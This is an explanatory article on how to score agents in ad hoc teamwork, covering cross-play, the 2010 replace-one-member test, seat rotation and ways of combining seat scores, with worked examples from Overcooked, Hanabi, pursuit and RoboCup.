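# Evaluating ad hoc teamwork: scoring an agent across seats, partners and the number of team members it controls

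## What ad hoc teamwork is and why it is hard to score

Ad hoc teamwork is cooperation towards a shared goal with teammates that an agent has never met and could not coordinate with in advance. In this literature, an agent is anything that observes a situation and acts in it, such as a robot, a game-playing program or a person. AI researchers care about the problem because robots from different manufacturers may have to share a warehouse or an earthquake site without having been tested together.

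The usual example is a pick-up football game, in which a few strangers meet in a park, split into two sides and start playing. Some of them may not share a language, yet a good player soon finds a useful role, playing in the centre of the pitch if the others are weaker than she is and in a supporting position if they are stronger. Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) used this example in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, where they challenged the AI field to create a single autonomous agent that can work "efficiently and robustly" with previously unknown teammates on tasks to which every team member can contribute.

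Three conditions define ad hoc teamwork. First, the agent does not know which teammates it has, although it may know what kinds exist. Second, the team has a shared goal. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) also allows private aims, such as a striker's bonus for scoring, if they do not conflict with the shared goal. Third, there is no prior coordination, so the agent and its teammates cannot train together or agree on roles or signals before the start. The agent can influence its teammates through its actions during the game, but it cannot reprogram them.

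Four settings are common in the research. One is Overcooked, which *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) adapted from a video game. Two cooks share a small kitchen, where they fill a pot with three onions, wait for the soup to cook, plate it and deliver it for 20 points. In one kitchen layout the cooks mostly get in each other's way, and in another neither can serve a soup alone.

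Hanabi is a card game for two to five players, who see everyone's cards except their own. They try to lay out five colours in order from 1 to 5, for at most 25 points. Hints are scarce and may only point out cards of one colour or one rank. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) explains that good players therefore read extra meaning into each other's moves.

Level-based foraging comes from *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2015). Players and food items are scattered over a grid, and each has a level. Players next to an item can collect it only if their levels add up to at least the item's level, so some items need two or more players at once.

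In RoboCup drop-in football, players that different laboratories built for the annual RoboCup robot competition play together in new, mixed teams. *The RoboCup 2013 Drop-In Player Challenges* (MacAlpine, Genter and colleagues, 2014) describes three such events, one with real robots and two in simulation.

### The terms of a test

The agent under evaluation is the *candidate*. Papers also call it the ego agent, the ad hoc agent or the focal agent. Its *partners* are the teammates its designer does not control, and the evaluator draws them from a *partner pool*. Sometimes one designer supplies several members of a team, as in the simulated RoboCup events, where each entrant sent two players. Those members are the *controlled agents*.

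Every agent follows a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions from what it has observed. The rule can be simple, such as "go to the nearest food", or it can include learning, such as "find out which food the partner prefers, then help with it". The total reward that the team earns in one game is its *return*. Since most games involve chance, researchers usually work with the expected return $J(\pi, P)$, the average over very many games in which a candidate with policy $\pi$ plays with a set of partners $P$.

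The *best response* to those partners is the policy that maximizes $J(\pi, P)$, so it changes with the partners. For example, the best response is roughly to plate and deliver when the other cook only fetches onions, and to fetch onions when the other cook only delivers.

A *seat* is a fixed place in the task, with its own starting position, turn order, observations or abilities. A *role* is the job an agent does in the team. Sometimes the seat determines the role. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy remark, for example, that player 1 in a model of a football team may simply be the goalkeeper. A role can also be settled during play. In the real-robot event at RoboCup 2013, the first defender to enter the goal box became the goalkeeper for the rest of the game. A *line-up* is the set of agents that make up a team in one game, regardless of who sits where, and a *seating* is a line-up with each agent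 assigned to a seat. Three different agents filling three seats can form one line-up and six seatings.

A *training run* is one execution of a learning algorithm from one random seed, the number that fixes the algorithm's random choices. It produces one policy or one team that learned together. In *self-play*, all team members come from the same process and are often copies of one agent. In *cross-play*, they come from separate processes, such as two training runs or the work of two laboratories. A *convention* is an arbitrary way of coordinating that works only if every team member follows it, like driving on the left.

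### Two perfect agents that score nothing together

A small game shows how conventions affect a score. Two players each choose A or B at the same time, without talking. The team gets 1 point if their choices match and 0 otherwise. Suppose one training run produces an agent that always plays A and another produces one that always plays B.

| | Partner always plays A | Partner always plays B |
|---|---|---|
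| **Candidate always plays A** | 1 | 0 |
| **Candidate always plays B** | 0 | 1 |

Each agent scores a perfect 1 with its own copy and 0 with the other. A and B are equally good choices, so an evaluator could not find a flaw in either agent by examining it alone. If half the runs settle on A and half on B, agents from this algorithm average 1 in self-play and ½ with a partner from a new run. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives a physical example in which robots learn in self-play to avoid each other by swerving left or right, but crash half the time when they meet robots from another run.

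The partner pool matters just as much. If 70% of the pool plays A, the A-player now averages 0.7 and the B-player 0.3, even though neither agent has changed. A pool with the opposite mix would reverse the ranking.

Suppose the same pair now plays ten rounds, and we add a third agent that picks at random in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. With any partner that sticks to one letter, it scores 9.5 out of 10 on average, half a point from the first round and 9 from the rest. With a copy of itself, it averages only 5. If the two match in the first round, they match in every round. If they don't, each switches to the letter the other has just played, and they never match. So the agent that adapts best to partners that never change their letter has the lowest self-play score of the three.

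The same thing happens at full scale. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained Hanabi agents with four variants of one learning method, twelve runs for each variant, and then paired agents from different runs of the same variant. In self-play the four variants averaged between 23.93 and 24.09 points out of 25. In cross-play they averaged 2.52, 15.32, 17.65 and 22.07, a gap of nearly 20 points that self-play did not show. In the weakest variant, one agent would hint at a colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner from another run would take the hint as "play your second card".

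Training methods have improved since then. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs*, varied the bonus that a common learning algorithm gives for keeping choices random during training. A small bonus produced the best self-play scores in Hanabi but very low cross-play scores. A larger bonus lowered self-play scores slightly and raised cross-play scores almost to the same level. Incompatible conventions are therefore avoidable even in a hard game, but cross-play is still needed to check whether a given method has avoided them.

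### Ad hoc teamwork and zero-shot coordination

The Hanabi experiment by Hu and colleagues belongs to a neighbouring field, zero-shot coordination, which they introduced in the same paper. In that field, according to *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025), designers agree on a learning rule, each runs it independently without even agreeing on random seeds, and the resulting agents are then tested together in cross-play. The aim is a learning rule that produces agents that work well together. In ad hoc teamwork, the partners are given, and one agent has to work well with them, even if they were poorly designed for teamwork.

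The two aims can call for opposite behaviour. Treutlein and colleagues show this with a game that Hu and colleagues devised. Two players each pull one of ten levers and get a reward only if they pull the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine, and which one varies from run to run. A candidate paired with one of these agents at random does best by also pulling one of the nine, for an expected return of 1/9, or about 0.11. But if all the designers want a choice that strangers can agree on, their agents should pull the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that stands out. An agent that does so scores 0 with any of the self-play agents, since the two never pull the same lever.

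Ad hoc teamwork and zero-shot coordination also differ in adaptation. Hu and colleagues point out that ad hoc teamwork research usually expects an agent to learn about its partners while playing with them, whereas pure zero-shot coordination leaves no time for that. Mirsky and colleagues still classify zero-shot coordination as a special case of ad hoc teamwork, in which all agents receive identical rewards. The classification matters less to an evaluator than what the score measures. An ad hoc teamwork score measures how one agent performs with a particular pool of partners, whereas a zero-shot coordination score measures a learning algorithm, because that algorithm also produces the partners.

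The test methods still overlap because both fields must team up agents that did not train together and record the team's score. They often use the same agents, too. Bard and colleagues proposed testing ad hoc teamwork in Hanabi with a pool of agents that the candidate has never encountered, which could include self-play agents. According to *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026), researchers in zero-shot coordination normally train one implementation from several random seeds, pair the resulting agents and treat a large gap between self-play and cross-play scores as a sign of arbitrary conventions. Such pairings are easy to run, and Hu and colleagues defend them as a first filter because agents that cannot cooperate with another run of the same program are unlikely to cooperate with a partner from elsewhere, let alone a human.

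### One result, several causes

Stone and colleagues insist that an ad hoc team agent is "fundamentally an individual agent". Their evaluation swaps rival candidates into the same place in a team, but it scores the whole team on one attempt at a task. This mismatch is the basic difficulty in scoring ad hoc teamwork. In a football match, for example, everyone on the winning side shares the same 3–1 result. The evaluator wants to know how much one player contributed, but the result also depends on the seat, the partners, the task and chance.

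Carroll and colleagues found the seat effect in Overcooked. They paired their agents with a model that imitates human play, then switched the two starting positions and ran the tests again. The switch mattered most in asymmetric kitchens, such as one where the layout makes it easier for one cook to put onions in the pots and for the other to deliver soup. A candidate tested only from the better position will look like the better teammate.

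A low return "could reflect either a poor AHT agent or simply a weak teammate", according to *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for ad hoc teamwork (AHT) experiments. In the kitchen tasks of Carroll and colleagues, even an agent trained directly with the human model used in the test earned less with that model than self-play agents earned with themselves, because the model's mistakes limited what any team containing it could achieve. In larger teams, two partners from the pool may also coordinate poorly with each other, which lowers the candidate's score even if the candidate plays well.

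Changing the task can reverse the ranking of two agents. *JaxAHT* compared a plain learning algorithm with MeLIBA, which builds an explicit model of its partner. MeLIBA did substantially better in two Overcooked kitchens and markedly worse in a reduced version of Hanabi. The paper explains that Overcooked pushes the cooks into complementary roles, so it helps to know which partner one has. This is plausible, but the study did not test it separately. Tasks also require ability apart from teamwork, so *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), a benchmark for AI models, first has each model attempt every task alone and then scores its teamwork only on the tasks it passes.

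Luck also affects an agent's score, especially when there are few games. Nine entrants took part in the two-dimensional simulation event at RoboCup 2013, and the organisers scored each by the average goal difference of the teams it played on. There were only seven games, with six entrants in each, so each entrant played four or five times. AUTMasterminds finished last, with an average of −2.8 goals. MacAlpine and colleagues later replayed the event with every possible combination of entrants, a total of 4,200 games, and the same program came third, with an average of +1.7. The replays ran on different computers, which may account for part of the change, but the organisers had already judged seven games too few for a reliable ranking. Thousands of replays are not practical with real robots. Over three years of drop-in competition in RoboCup's Standard Platform League, where everyone uses the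 same model of robot, Genter, Laue and Stone counted 56 entries and 510 minutes of play.

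## The 2010 test: replace one team member and compare

In 2010, Stone and colleagues proposed a way to compare two candidates while keeping most other influences on the result constant. The evaluator removes one member from a working team and has each candidate fill the gap in turn. The candidate whose team scores more is the better one.

### The procedure step by step

Stone and colleagues write the test as Evaluate($a_0, a_1, A, D$), where $a_0$ and $a_1$ are the two candidates, $A$ is the partner pool and $D$ is a domain, meaning a collection of tasks. In robot football, for instance, each task could be a match against a particular opponent. A domain may also contain a single task that the team performs repeatedly.

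The evaluator also needs a score $s(B, d)$ for a set of agents $B$ performing task $d$ once. The score could be goals, total reward or time taken, with the sign chosen so that larger is better. Chance may affect the score, so the evaluator uses its average over many attempts, written $E[s(B, d)]$.

Two running totals, $r_0$ and $r_1$, start at zero. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Draw a task $d$ from $D$.
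2. Draw a team $B$ of at least two agents from $A$, at random, such that $E[s(B, d)]$ is at least a minimum score $s_{\min}$.
3. Remove one member of $B$ at random. The rest of the team is $B^-$.
4. Add $a_0$ to $B^-$, let this team perform $d$, and add its score to $r_0$.
5. Add $a_1$ to the same $B^-$, let this team perform the same $d$, and add its score to $r_1$.

If $r_0$ ends up larger than $r_1$, then $a_0$ is the better ad hoc team player, but only for domain $D$ and pool $A$.

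The candidates know $D$ and $A$ in advance, but not which partners they will have in a given round. The pool can be infinite, and the candidates may then know only a few limits on its members, such as that no partner moves faster than 2 metres per second.

### What the minimum score guarantees

Every partner in the pool has to be competent, which Stone and colleagues define like this:

$$\forall a \in A,\ \forall d \in D,\ \exists B \subset A \ \text{ such that } \ a \in B \ \text{ and } \ E[s(B, d)] \geq s_{\min}$$

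The formula means that, for every partner and every task, the pool contains at least one team that includes this partner and reaches the minimum score on average. The paper's sentence introducing the formula is slightly stricter because it requires one team that reaches the minimum on all tasks. The formula allows a different team for each task, which fits the procedure better because step 2 checks the minimum only for the task just drawn.

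This definition of competence is lenient because it applies to teams, so a partner can qualify because of its teammates' work. If two good foragers can reach the minimum by themselves, a third agent that stands in a corner out of the way also counts as competent. This cannot happen in a task that needs every member, such as pushing a box too heavy for a smaller team.

The minimum also applies only to the original team. The team may fall below it when a member leaves, even after a candidate fills the gap. For example, a football team may reach the minimum only because it has a goalkeeper, and the goalkeeper may be the member who leaves.

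*Empirical Evaluation of Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Pursuit Domain* (Barrett, Stone and Kraus, 2011) reports the first experiments with the procedure. Four predators chase a randomly moving prey across a grid whose edges wrap around, and they catch it by surrounding it on all four sides. The score is the number of steps this takes, so lower is better. "Greedy" predators each head for the nearest free cell next to the prey. "Teammate-aware" predators divide those cells among themselves and expect the others to make way. On a 5×5 grid, four greedy predators need 7.74 steps on average and four teammate-aware ones need 7.41, but one greedy predator with three teammate-aware ones needs 13.75. The test should expose this kind of failure, where agents that do well with their own kind do badly in a mixed team.

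*An Analysis Framework for Ad Hoc Teamwork Tasks* (Barrett and Stone, 2012) explains that the test has a minimum because a candidate, however good, may be unable to do the task with very weak partners. Rounds with such partners take time and add noise without helping to distinguish the candidates.

The level of the minimum changes what the test measures, though. In the pursuit experiments, Barrett and colleagues set it at 15 steps on the 5×5 grid, and only 12 of 41 programs written by students met it. *Making Friends on the Fly*, a later article by Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues, added 29 of the 31 programs from a second class, leaving out only one that never caught the prey and one that took too long to compute its moves. A candidate that does well with the 12 can join good teams. The 29 cover a wider range of ability, so they also test whether it can cope with poor ones.

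Checking the minimum also requires knowing the expected score of the original teams, so the evaluator usually has to run them first. A pool of ten agents contains 1,013 different teams of two or more, and each team may have to play many games on each task.

### A worked example

Suppose the domain is three-a-side football and the pool has four partners: a goalkeeper K, a defender D, and two forwards, F and G. The score is the goal difference and the minimum is 0, so a team qualifies if it at least draws on average. Any team with K does so against every opponent, while D, F and G together lose by two goals on average. The possible teams are therefore KDF, KDG and KFG.

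Candidate $a_0$ is an excellent forward that never goes in goal. Candidate $a_1$ is a more ordinary player, but it goes in goal if nobody else does. Three rounds might look like this:

| Round | Opponent | Team drawn | Removed | Score with $a_0$ | Score with $a_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reds | K, D, F | F | +2 | +1 |
| 2 | Blues | K, F, G | K | −3 | 0 |
| 3 | Greens | K, D, G | D | +2 | +1 |
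| **Total** | | | | **+1** | **+2** |

So $a_1$ wins by one goal because of round 2, although $a_0$ did better in the other two rounds. The team drawn in round 2 met the minimum, but replacing K with $a_0$ left it without a goalkeeper, much like the line-up that the minimum had ruled out.

If the evaluator had happened to remove F in round 2, and $a_0$ had been one goal better as in the other rounds, $a_0$ would have won by three. How likely is that kind of reversal? All three qualifying teams contain K, so K drops out in a third of rounds on average. Say that $a_0$ is always one goal better when K stays and three goals worse when K leaves. Its average advantage per round is then

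$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 - \tfrac{1}{3} \times 3 = -\tfrac{1}{3},$$

which means that $a_1$ wins in the long run. But the chance that K stays in all three rounds is $(2/3)^3 = 8/27$, or about 30%, and in that case the test picks $a_0$. These odds leave out luck in the matches themselves, which would make three rounds even less reliable.

### What the design gets right

Both candidates face the same opponent with the same two partners in every round of the example. If the evaluator drew partners separately for each candidate, one could win just by getting partners who are easier to work with. Testing both in the same conditions also reduces the number of games needed for a clear result.

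In the pursuit experiments, Barrett and colleagues took this idea further by defining a task to include the starting positions, the prey's moves and the order in which colliding agents move, and keeping all of these the same for every candidate. Two candidates that made the same moves on the same task would therefore get the same result. They averaged results over 1,000 runs and used paired t-tests, which use the difference between two candidates on each task.

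The test's other strength is that it scores an individual agent. Neither candidate plays with a copy of itself, so private conventions don't help it. If the pool contained only partners that never change their letter, the copying agent from the matching game would get its high score, and its poor result in self-play wouldn't count.

Even so, the evaluator observes only team scores. Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore place the agent on many different teams and average the scores. This average estimates everything the agent brings to a team, including its individual ability, so a fast robot that ignores its partners could beat a slow one that helps them. For this reason, Stone and colleagues say in their slides for the 2010 paper that the comparison is most meaningful when the candidates have similar individual abilities.

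Removing a team member at random also determines which role is left empty. Stone and colleagues want a good team player to adapt to the role that is missing. If a team has no goalkeeper, for example, the newcomer should notice and take the job. The test can only check this if goalkeepers are sometimes removed, and how often that happens depends on the pool. If the pool is mostly forwards, the candidate will mostly replace forwards. An evaluator who cares equally about every role would have to choose whom to remove instead of removing someone at random.

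Not everyone who uses the framework keeps the random removal. In the football part of *Making Friends on the Fly*, the candidate joins attackers from one of seven existing teams. The researchers selected these attackers by fixed player numbers, choosing the numbers that tended to be used in attack. This is a sensible way to get a working attack, but it doesn't show whether the candidate can fill a different gap in the team.

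### What the procedure leaves open

The 2010 paper doesn't specify how many times to "repeat" the round, and it declares a winner on any difference in the totals. The example above shows how easily three rounds can mislead. Barrett and Stone require the difference to be significant. *Making Friends on the Fly* makes the number of rounds $n$ an explicit setting and reports the average score $r/n$ instead of the total.

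Both papers also rewrite the procedure to evaluate one candidate at a time, so a laboratory can test a new agent without rerunning every old one. But if the evaluator draws new tasks and teams for each candidate, the comparison loses its main strength, which is that every candidate faces the same ones. Saving the list of draws and reusing it for every candidate avoids this problem.

The procedure doesn't specify seats. It writes the new team as $\{a_0\} \cup B^-$, a set, which has no order. The obvious reading is that the candidate takes the seat of the agent it replaces, but the remaining members could also change seats. *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) avoids this ambiguity with a formula that averages the results of placing the candidate in each position.

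The instruction to draw a team "randomly" is also incomplete, because there are several ways to draw one. Of the 1,013 possible teams in a pool of ten, only 45 have two members. If every team is equally likely, pairs make up about 4% of rounds. If the evaluator first picks a size from two to ten and then picks the members, pairs make up 11%. A candidate that works well in small teams and badly in large ones would score better under the second method. The minimum score shifts the odds further. In the example, K was in every qualifying team and each of the others was in only two. For an infinite pool, there may be no obvious way to give every agent an equal chance.

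When tasks use different scales, adding up raw scores gives too much weight to the task with the larger scores. For example, a domain might have a foraging task worth at most 1 point per game and a kitchen task in which each soup earns 20. Over ten games of each, a candidate that is half a point better in every foraging game gains 5 points, but it loses 20 if it delivers one fewer soup in a single kitchen game. Using the same minimum score for both tasks also makes little sense.

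Evaluators can put the scores on a common scale before averaging, as *JaxAHT* does in its benchmark. It reports average normalized returns with 95% confidence intervals, computed by resampling the results many times. Barrett and Stone also allow measures other than a sum, such as worst-case performance. In the football example, the worst result is −3 for $a_0$ and 0 for $a_1$, so $a_1$ also wins on this measure.

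### Partners that know they are on an ad hoc team

Most examples in the 2010 paper involve partners that may not even know they are on a team. Stone and colleagues call this the simplest case and say that the challenge should eventually include partners that know they are on an ad hoc team. The candidate and such a partner may each be trying to work out what the other is doing.

If the partners remember what they learn, the candidate that plays second meets partners that have already practised with its rival, so the two candidates don't face the same team. The evaluator would have to reset the partners' memories after every game, which is easy with software but can't be done when the partners are people.

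A partner can react to the candidate without knowing anything about teamwork. Barrett and Stone measure how strongly a partner's next action depends on what the candidate does, on a scale from 0 to 1. In a two-action matching game, a partner that always copies the candidate's previous move scores 1. If it copies with probability 9/10 and otherwise plays the first action, it scores 0.758. The predators in *Making Friends on the Fly* score about 0.72 to 0.80 because they constantly move in response to one another, but they don't learn from the candidate over time.

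More recent tests deliberately include reactive partners. *ConventionPlay* (2026) uses three groups of partners, one of which covers the known conventions of each task evenly. Another consists of hand-written agents with limited abilities, such as a stubborn partner that matches the candidate's action only if it belongs to a particular set. To do well with this partner, the candidate has to find out which actions the partner can match. Partners could also use ad hoc teamwork methods themselves, which Mirsky and colleagues still listed as future work in 2022.

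### The test in practice: ATPO and RecBayes

Mirsky and colleagues also complained that the field had no standard way to compare its methods. Two studies from overlapping research groups show why citing the same procedure isn't enough to create a standard.

Ribeiro, Martinho and colleagues (2023), in *Making Friends in the Dark*, tested an agent called ATPO, which sees only part of its surroundings and cannot see its partner's actions. ATPO has a library of possible tasks and partners, with a prepared policy for each. As it observes the game, it updates the probability of each entry and gives more weight to the policies for the more probable entries. The test covered 11 domains and 70 combinations of task and partner. In each domain, ATPO and five other agents each played 32 trials, with a randomly chosen combination in each trial.

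The paper cites the 2010 method but does not remove a random team member. Its teams have only two members, and the candidate always plays as agent 0. In the Overcooked kitchen, the candidate is therefore always the helper that fetches onions and plates, never the cook, so the test does not measure how it would do in the other role.

One of the comparison agents, the random picker, has the same library as ATPO but chooses an entry at random at every step. In a simple navigation task it did worse than ATPO, as expected, with an average reward of 39.91 against 86.53. In Overcooked, however, it did better, with 27.94 against 25.31. An Overcooked game lasts at most 50 steps, and the team earns 100 points for delivering a soup and loses a point for every other step until then. The reported averages and spreads fit 19 deliveries in 32 games for the random picker and 18 for ATPO, so about one extra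 soup accounts for the whole difference.

One of the four possible cooks acts at random, so an agent would play with it in about eight of its 32 games, give or take two or three. If the agents' draws differed, one extra game with this cook could have reversed their order, so using the same draws for every agent would have helped. A strict minimum score would probably have excluded this cook from the pool.

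*RecBayes* (Ribeiro, Oren and colleagues, 2025) followed the original more closely. It first ran a complete team, then replaced one randomly chosen member with the agent under test. The domains were level-based foraging and a version of the pursuit game, on 7×7 and 10×10 grids where each agent sees only the cells near it. The RecBayes agent has already encountered all the teams and tasks and must recognise which ones it is facing. The 2010 rules allow this because candidates may know the pool, but the experiment doesn't test how an agent copes with a new kind of partner.

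Each experiment combined one agent, one team, one task and one grid size, and consisted of 16 trials. The researchers also trained the learning agents from three different starting points, for a total of 12,544 trials. Despite the large total, each comparison used few trials. In one set of pursuit tests on the larger grid, the complete teams needed 42.23 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 73.61, so the average of 16 trials has a standard error of about 18 steps.

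Running the complete team first shows whether the team would have done better with its original member, which the 2010 procedure can't show. The earlier pursuit experiments made the same comparison. On a 20×20 grid, teams of student-written predators took 37.83 steps to catch the prey, and 26.47 after a planning agent replaced one of them.

RecBayes turns this comparison into a score that can cover several tasks:

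$$\text{normalized score} = \frac{\text{steps with a random agent} - \text{steps with the candidate}}{\text{steps with a random agent} - \text{steps with the original member}}$$

A candidate that matches the original member gets 1, and one that does no better than an agent moving at random gets 0. The researchers call anything above 0.90 near optimal. But random agents are so bad at these tasks that the scale hides large differences. In one foraging test on the 10×10 grid, the original team needed 9.34 steps, the team with a random agent needed 411.84, and the team with one version of RecBayes needed 33.86. That version scores 0.94, although its team took more than three and a half times as long as the original.

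## Testing the candidate in every seat

The 2010 procedure does not specify which seat the candidate takes. When the seats require different skills, evaluators usually use seat rotation, in which the candidate plays each seat in turn with the same partners and on the same tasks.

### What can differ between seats

Seats differ most visibly in their starting position. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested agents in Burrito-PO, a two-player cooking game where each agent sees only the 7×7 block of squares around it. In one of the game's four kitchens, counters divide the floor into two narrow strips. Each agent can reach different objects, and neither can finish a dish alone, so an agent's starting position also limits what it can do.

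Sometimes the seat itself gives an agent an ability. For instance, a football goalkeeper is allowed to handle the ball, and an evaluator could give one seat in level-based foraging a higher level than the others.

Seats can also differ in information. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) extends Overcooked with restricted views and facts that only one cook knows. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses one of the new kitchens, Demo Cook Simple, where only one agent sees the recipe. The other has to infer the dish from the ingredients its partner carries and puts in the pot. The informed agent therefore needs to act in ways that are easy to interpret, while its partner needs to interpret actions well, and a candidate may be good at one of these and poor at the other.

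Turn order can be the only difference between seats, which makes it easy to overlook. The player who starts a game of Hanabi has to act before receiving any hints. In a conversation, whoever writes first can settle how both sides refer to things.

### When rotation adds nothing

Two seats are interchangeable if swapping their labels leaves the game the same. Both seats must have the same starting positions with the same probabilities, the same kinds of observation and the same actions, and those actions must have the same effects on the game and the reward. The matching game with the letters A and B meets this condition because both players choose at the same time and know equally little, so rotating seats in that game only produces more games of the same kind.

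But this is true only if each agent also behaves the same way in both seats. Suppose a candidate plays A in seat 1 and B in seat 2. With a partner that always plays A, it scores 1 in seat 1 and 0 in seat 2, even though the game is symmetric. Learning agents can pick up such habits by accident, for example when they observe a kitchen in fixed coordinates and have practised mostly on one side of it. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* centres each observation on the agent, partly to make the agent less dependent on fixed coordinates.

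The same distinction affects how developers build agents. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave language models tools for writing and running programs and asked them to write policies that would work with unfamiliar partners. For OvercookedV2, where the roles differ, each model wrote a separate program for each role. For the cooperative card games Hanabi and Yokai, each model wrote one program for both players. The instructions for the card games still specified a test in both player positions, which is a sensible precaution because one player has to move first.

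When a candidate consists of two programs, its average over the seats combines the performance of both. A low score in one seat may come from an error in just one program, and the evaluator can find that error more easily by keeping the seat scores separate.

Unequal seats don't necessarily make it hard to work with strangers. Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents separately in several of the original Overcooked kitchens. In Asymmetric Advantages, where the layout favours different jobs for the two cooks, the agents averaged 278 points in both self-play and cross-play. In Coordination Ring, they averaged 214 in self-play and 96 in cross-play. An evaluator should not take a difference between seats as evidence of incompatible conventions.

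### The cross-play formulas

For two players, Wolski and colleagues define the cross-play score of two agents as the average over both seat orders:

$$XP(\pi_1, \pi_2) = \frac{1}{2}\Big(J(\pi_1^1, \pi_2^2) + J(\pi_2^1, \pi_1^2)\Big)$$

The subscript identifies the agent and the superscript the seat, so $\pi_1^2$ is agent 1's policy for seat 2. If agent 1 uses the same policy in both seats, $\pi_1^1$ and $\pi_1^2$ are identical. $J$ is still the expected return, with the policies now listed in seat order. In the first term, agent 1 is in seat 1 and agent 2 is in seat 2. In the second term, they swap seats.

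Researchers often show such results in a matrix, with one row for each agent in seat 1 and one column for each agent in seat 2. Here is an invented example with three agents:

| | A in seat 2 | B in seat 2 | C in seat 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A in seat 1** | 100 | 80 | 60 |
| **B in seat 1** | 50 | 100 | 70 |
| **C in seat 1** | 40 | 90 | 100 |

The diagonal contains the self-play scores. The team earns 80 with A in seat 1 and B in seat 2, and 50 when they swap, so their cross-play score is 65. Agent A averages 70 with the other two agents when it sits in seat 1 (the rest of its row) and 45 when it sits in seat 2 (the rest of its column).

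Playing each pair only once and filling in just the cells above the diagonal would save time, but A would always sit in seat 1 and C in seat 2. A would then average 70 and C 65, whereas over both seats A averages 57.5 and C still averages 65. Chirra and colleagues avoid this problem by playing both orders. Their six policies from each language model form 30 ordered pairs, and each pair plays 1,024 games.

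For larger teams, Chirra and colleagues average over every way of assigning the agents to the seats. With $M$ agents and $M$ seats, the formula is

$$XP(\pi_1, \dots, \pi_M) = \frac{1}{M!} \sum_{\phi} J\big(\pi^1_{\phi(1)}, \pi^2_{\phi(2)}, \dots, \pi^M_{\phi(M)}\big)$$

Here $\phi$ is one seating of the line-up, and $\phi(1)$ is the number of the agent in seat 1, so $\pi^1_{\phi(1)}$ is that agent's policy for seat 1. The sum runs over all $M!$ seatings, where $M! = M \times (M-1) \times \dots \times 1$, and dividing by $M!$ turns it into an average. With three agents, one of the six seatings puts agent 2 in seat 1, agent 3 in seat 2 and agent 1 in seat 3, so $\phi(1) = 2$, $\phi(2) = 3$ and $\phi(3) = 1$. With two agents, the formula reduces to the one above.

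Both formulas score a line-up as a whole, so every member gets the same score. To find out how the candidate does in each seat, the evaluator has to group the terms by the candidate's seat, which gives $(M-1)!$ terms for each of the $M$ seats.

Large teams can be tested with fewer seatings by moving every agent along one seat after each game. Agents A, B and C would sit in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Each agent occupies each seat once, and a team of five needs only five seatings instead of 120, but B always acts directly after A. In three-player Hanabi, for example, A might often hint at a card for the next player to play, and this rotation would never test whether C understands such hints when it is the next player.

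### Counting the seatings

How many seatings does a full rotation need? Suppose a game has $M$ seats and the pool has $n$ different partners, none of which may appear twice on a team. The candidate can take any of the $M$ seats. There are then $n$ choices for the first remaining seat, $n-1$ for the next and so on, until all $M-1$ partners have a place. The total is

$$M \times \frac{n!}{(n-M+1)!}$$

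For five seats and ten partners, this is $5 \times 10 \times 9 \times 8 \times 7 = 25{,}200$. Yet there are only 210 ways to choose four partners from ten if nobody cares where they sit. Each of these 210 partner sets, together with the candidate, can fill the five seats in 120 ways. With a pool of ten, the number grows quickly as the team gets larger:

| Seats | Partner sets | Seatings |
|---|---|---|
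| 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | 45 | 270 |
| 4 | 120 | 2,880 |
| 5 | 210 | 25,200 |

At one minute per game, playing each of the 25,200 seatings once would take 17 and a half days. A simulator that runs many games in parallel can manage this, but experiments with robots or human partners can't, so evaluators of larger teams usually have to play only a sample of the seatings.

Some of the seatings may be duplicates, however. Suppose one of five seats is the goalkeeper's and the other four are interchangeable. Each line-up then has five distinct seatings, one for each choice of goalkeeper, instead of 120. The total falls from 25,200 to 1,050, and no information is lost. The candidate should still be in goal in a fifth of the games if each seat is to count equally.

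In two-player games, full rotation only doubles the number of pairings. Yang and colleagues evaluated each candidate with 12 partners in both starting positions and played five games per seating, or $12 \times 2 \times 5 = 120$ games in each kitchen. They swapped positions because the agents' local views could make the two roles unequal. Both agents receive the same reward for a delivered dish, but each has its own observations and, during training, its own bonuses for useful steps such as washing plates.

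The main results give one average per kitchen, which combines both positions. In the divided kitchen, the seven methods averaged between 17.6 and 25.4 points, while in an open kitchen they ranged from 55.3 to 249.0. A combined average can't show whether the agents struggled on both sides of the divided kitchen or only on one. Reporting the two positions separately would have answered this without any new games.

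### From seat scores to a single score

Suppose candidate X averages 90 points in seat 1 and 40 in seat 2, while candidate Y averages 70 in both. An evaluator who tests only seat 1 would rank X 20 points ahead, even though Y has the higher average across both seats, 70 against 65.

Planned rotation prevents this mistake by guaranteeing an even split of seats. Random seating doesn't reliably prevent it when there are few games. If the software assigns seats at random in each of ten games, the chance of an even split is only about 25%. There is a 17% chance that X gets seat 1 at least seven times, which would raise its average to 75 or more and put it ahead of Y.

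But is an equal split what the evaluator wants? Three ways of combining the seat scores are common-sense choices, and they can disagree:

| Scoring rule | X | Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight mean | 65 | 70 | Y |
| Deployment-weighted mean, with 80% of games in seat 1 | 80 | 70 | X |
| Worst seat | 40 | 70 | Y |

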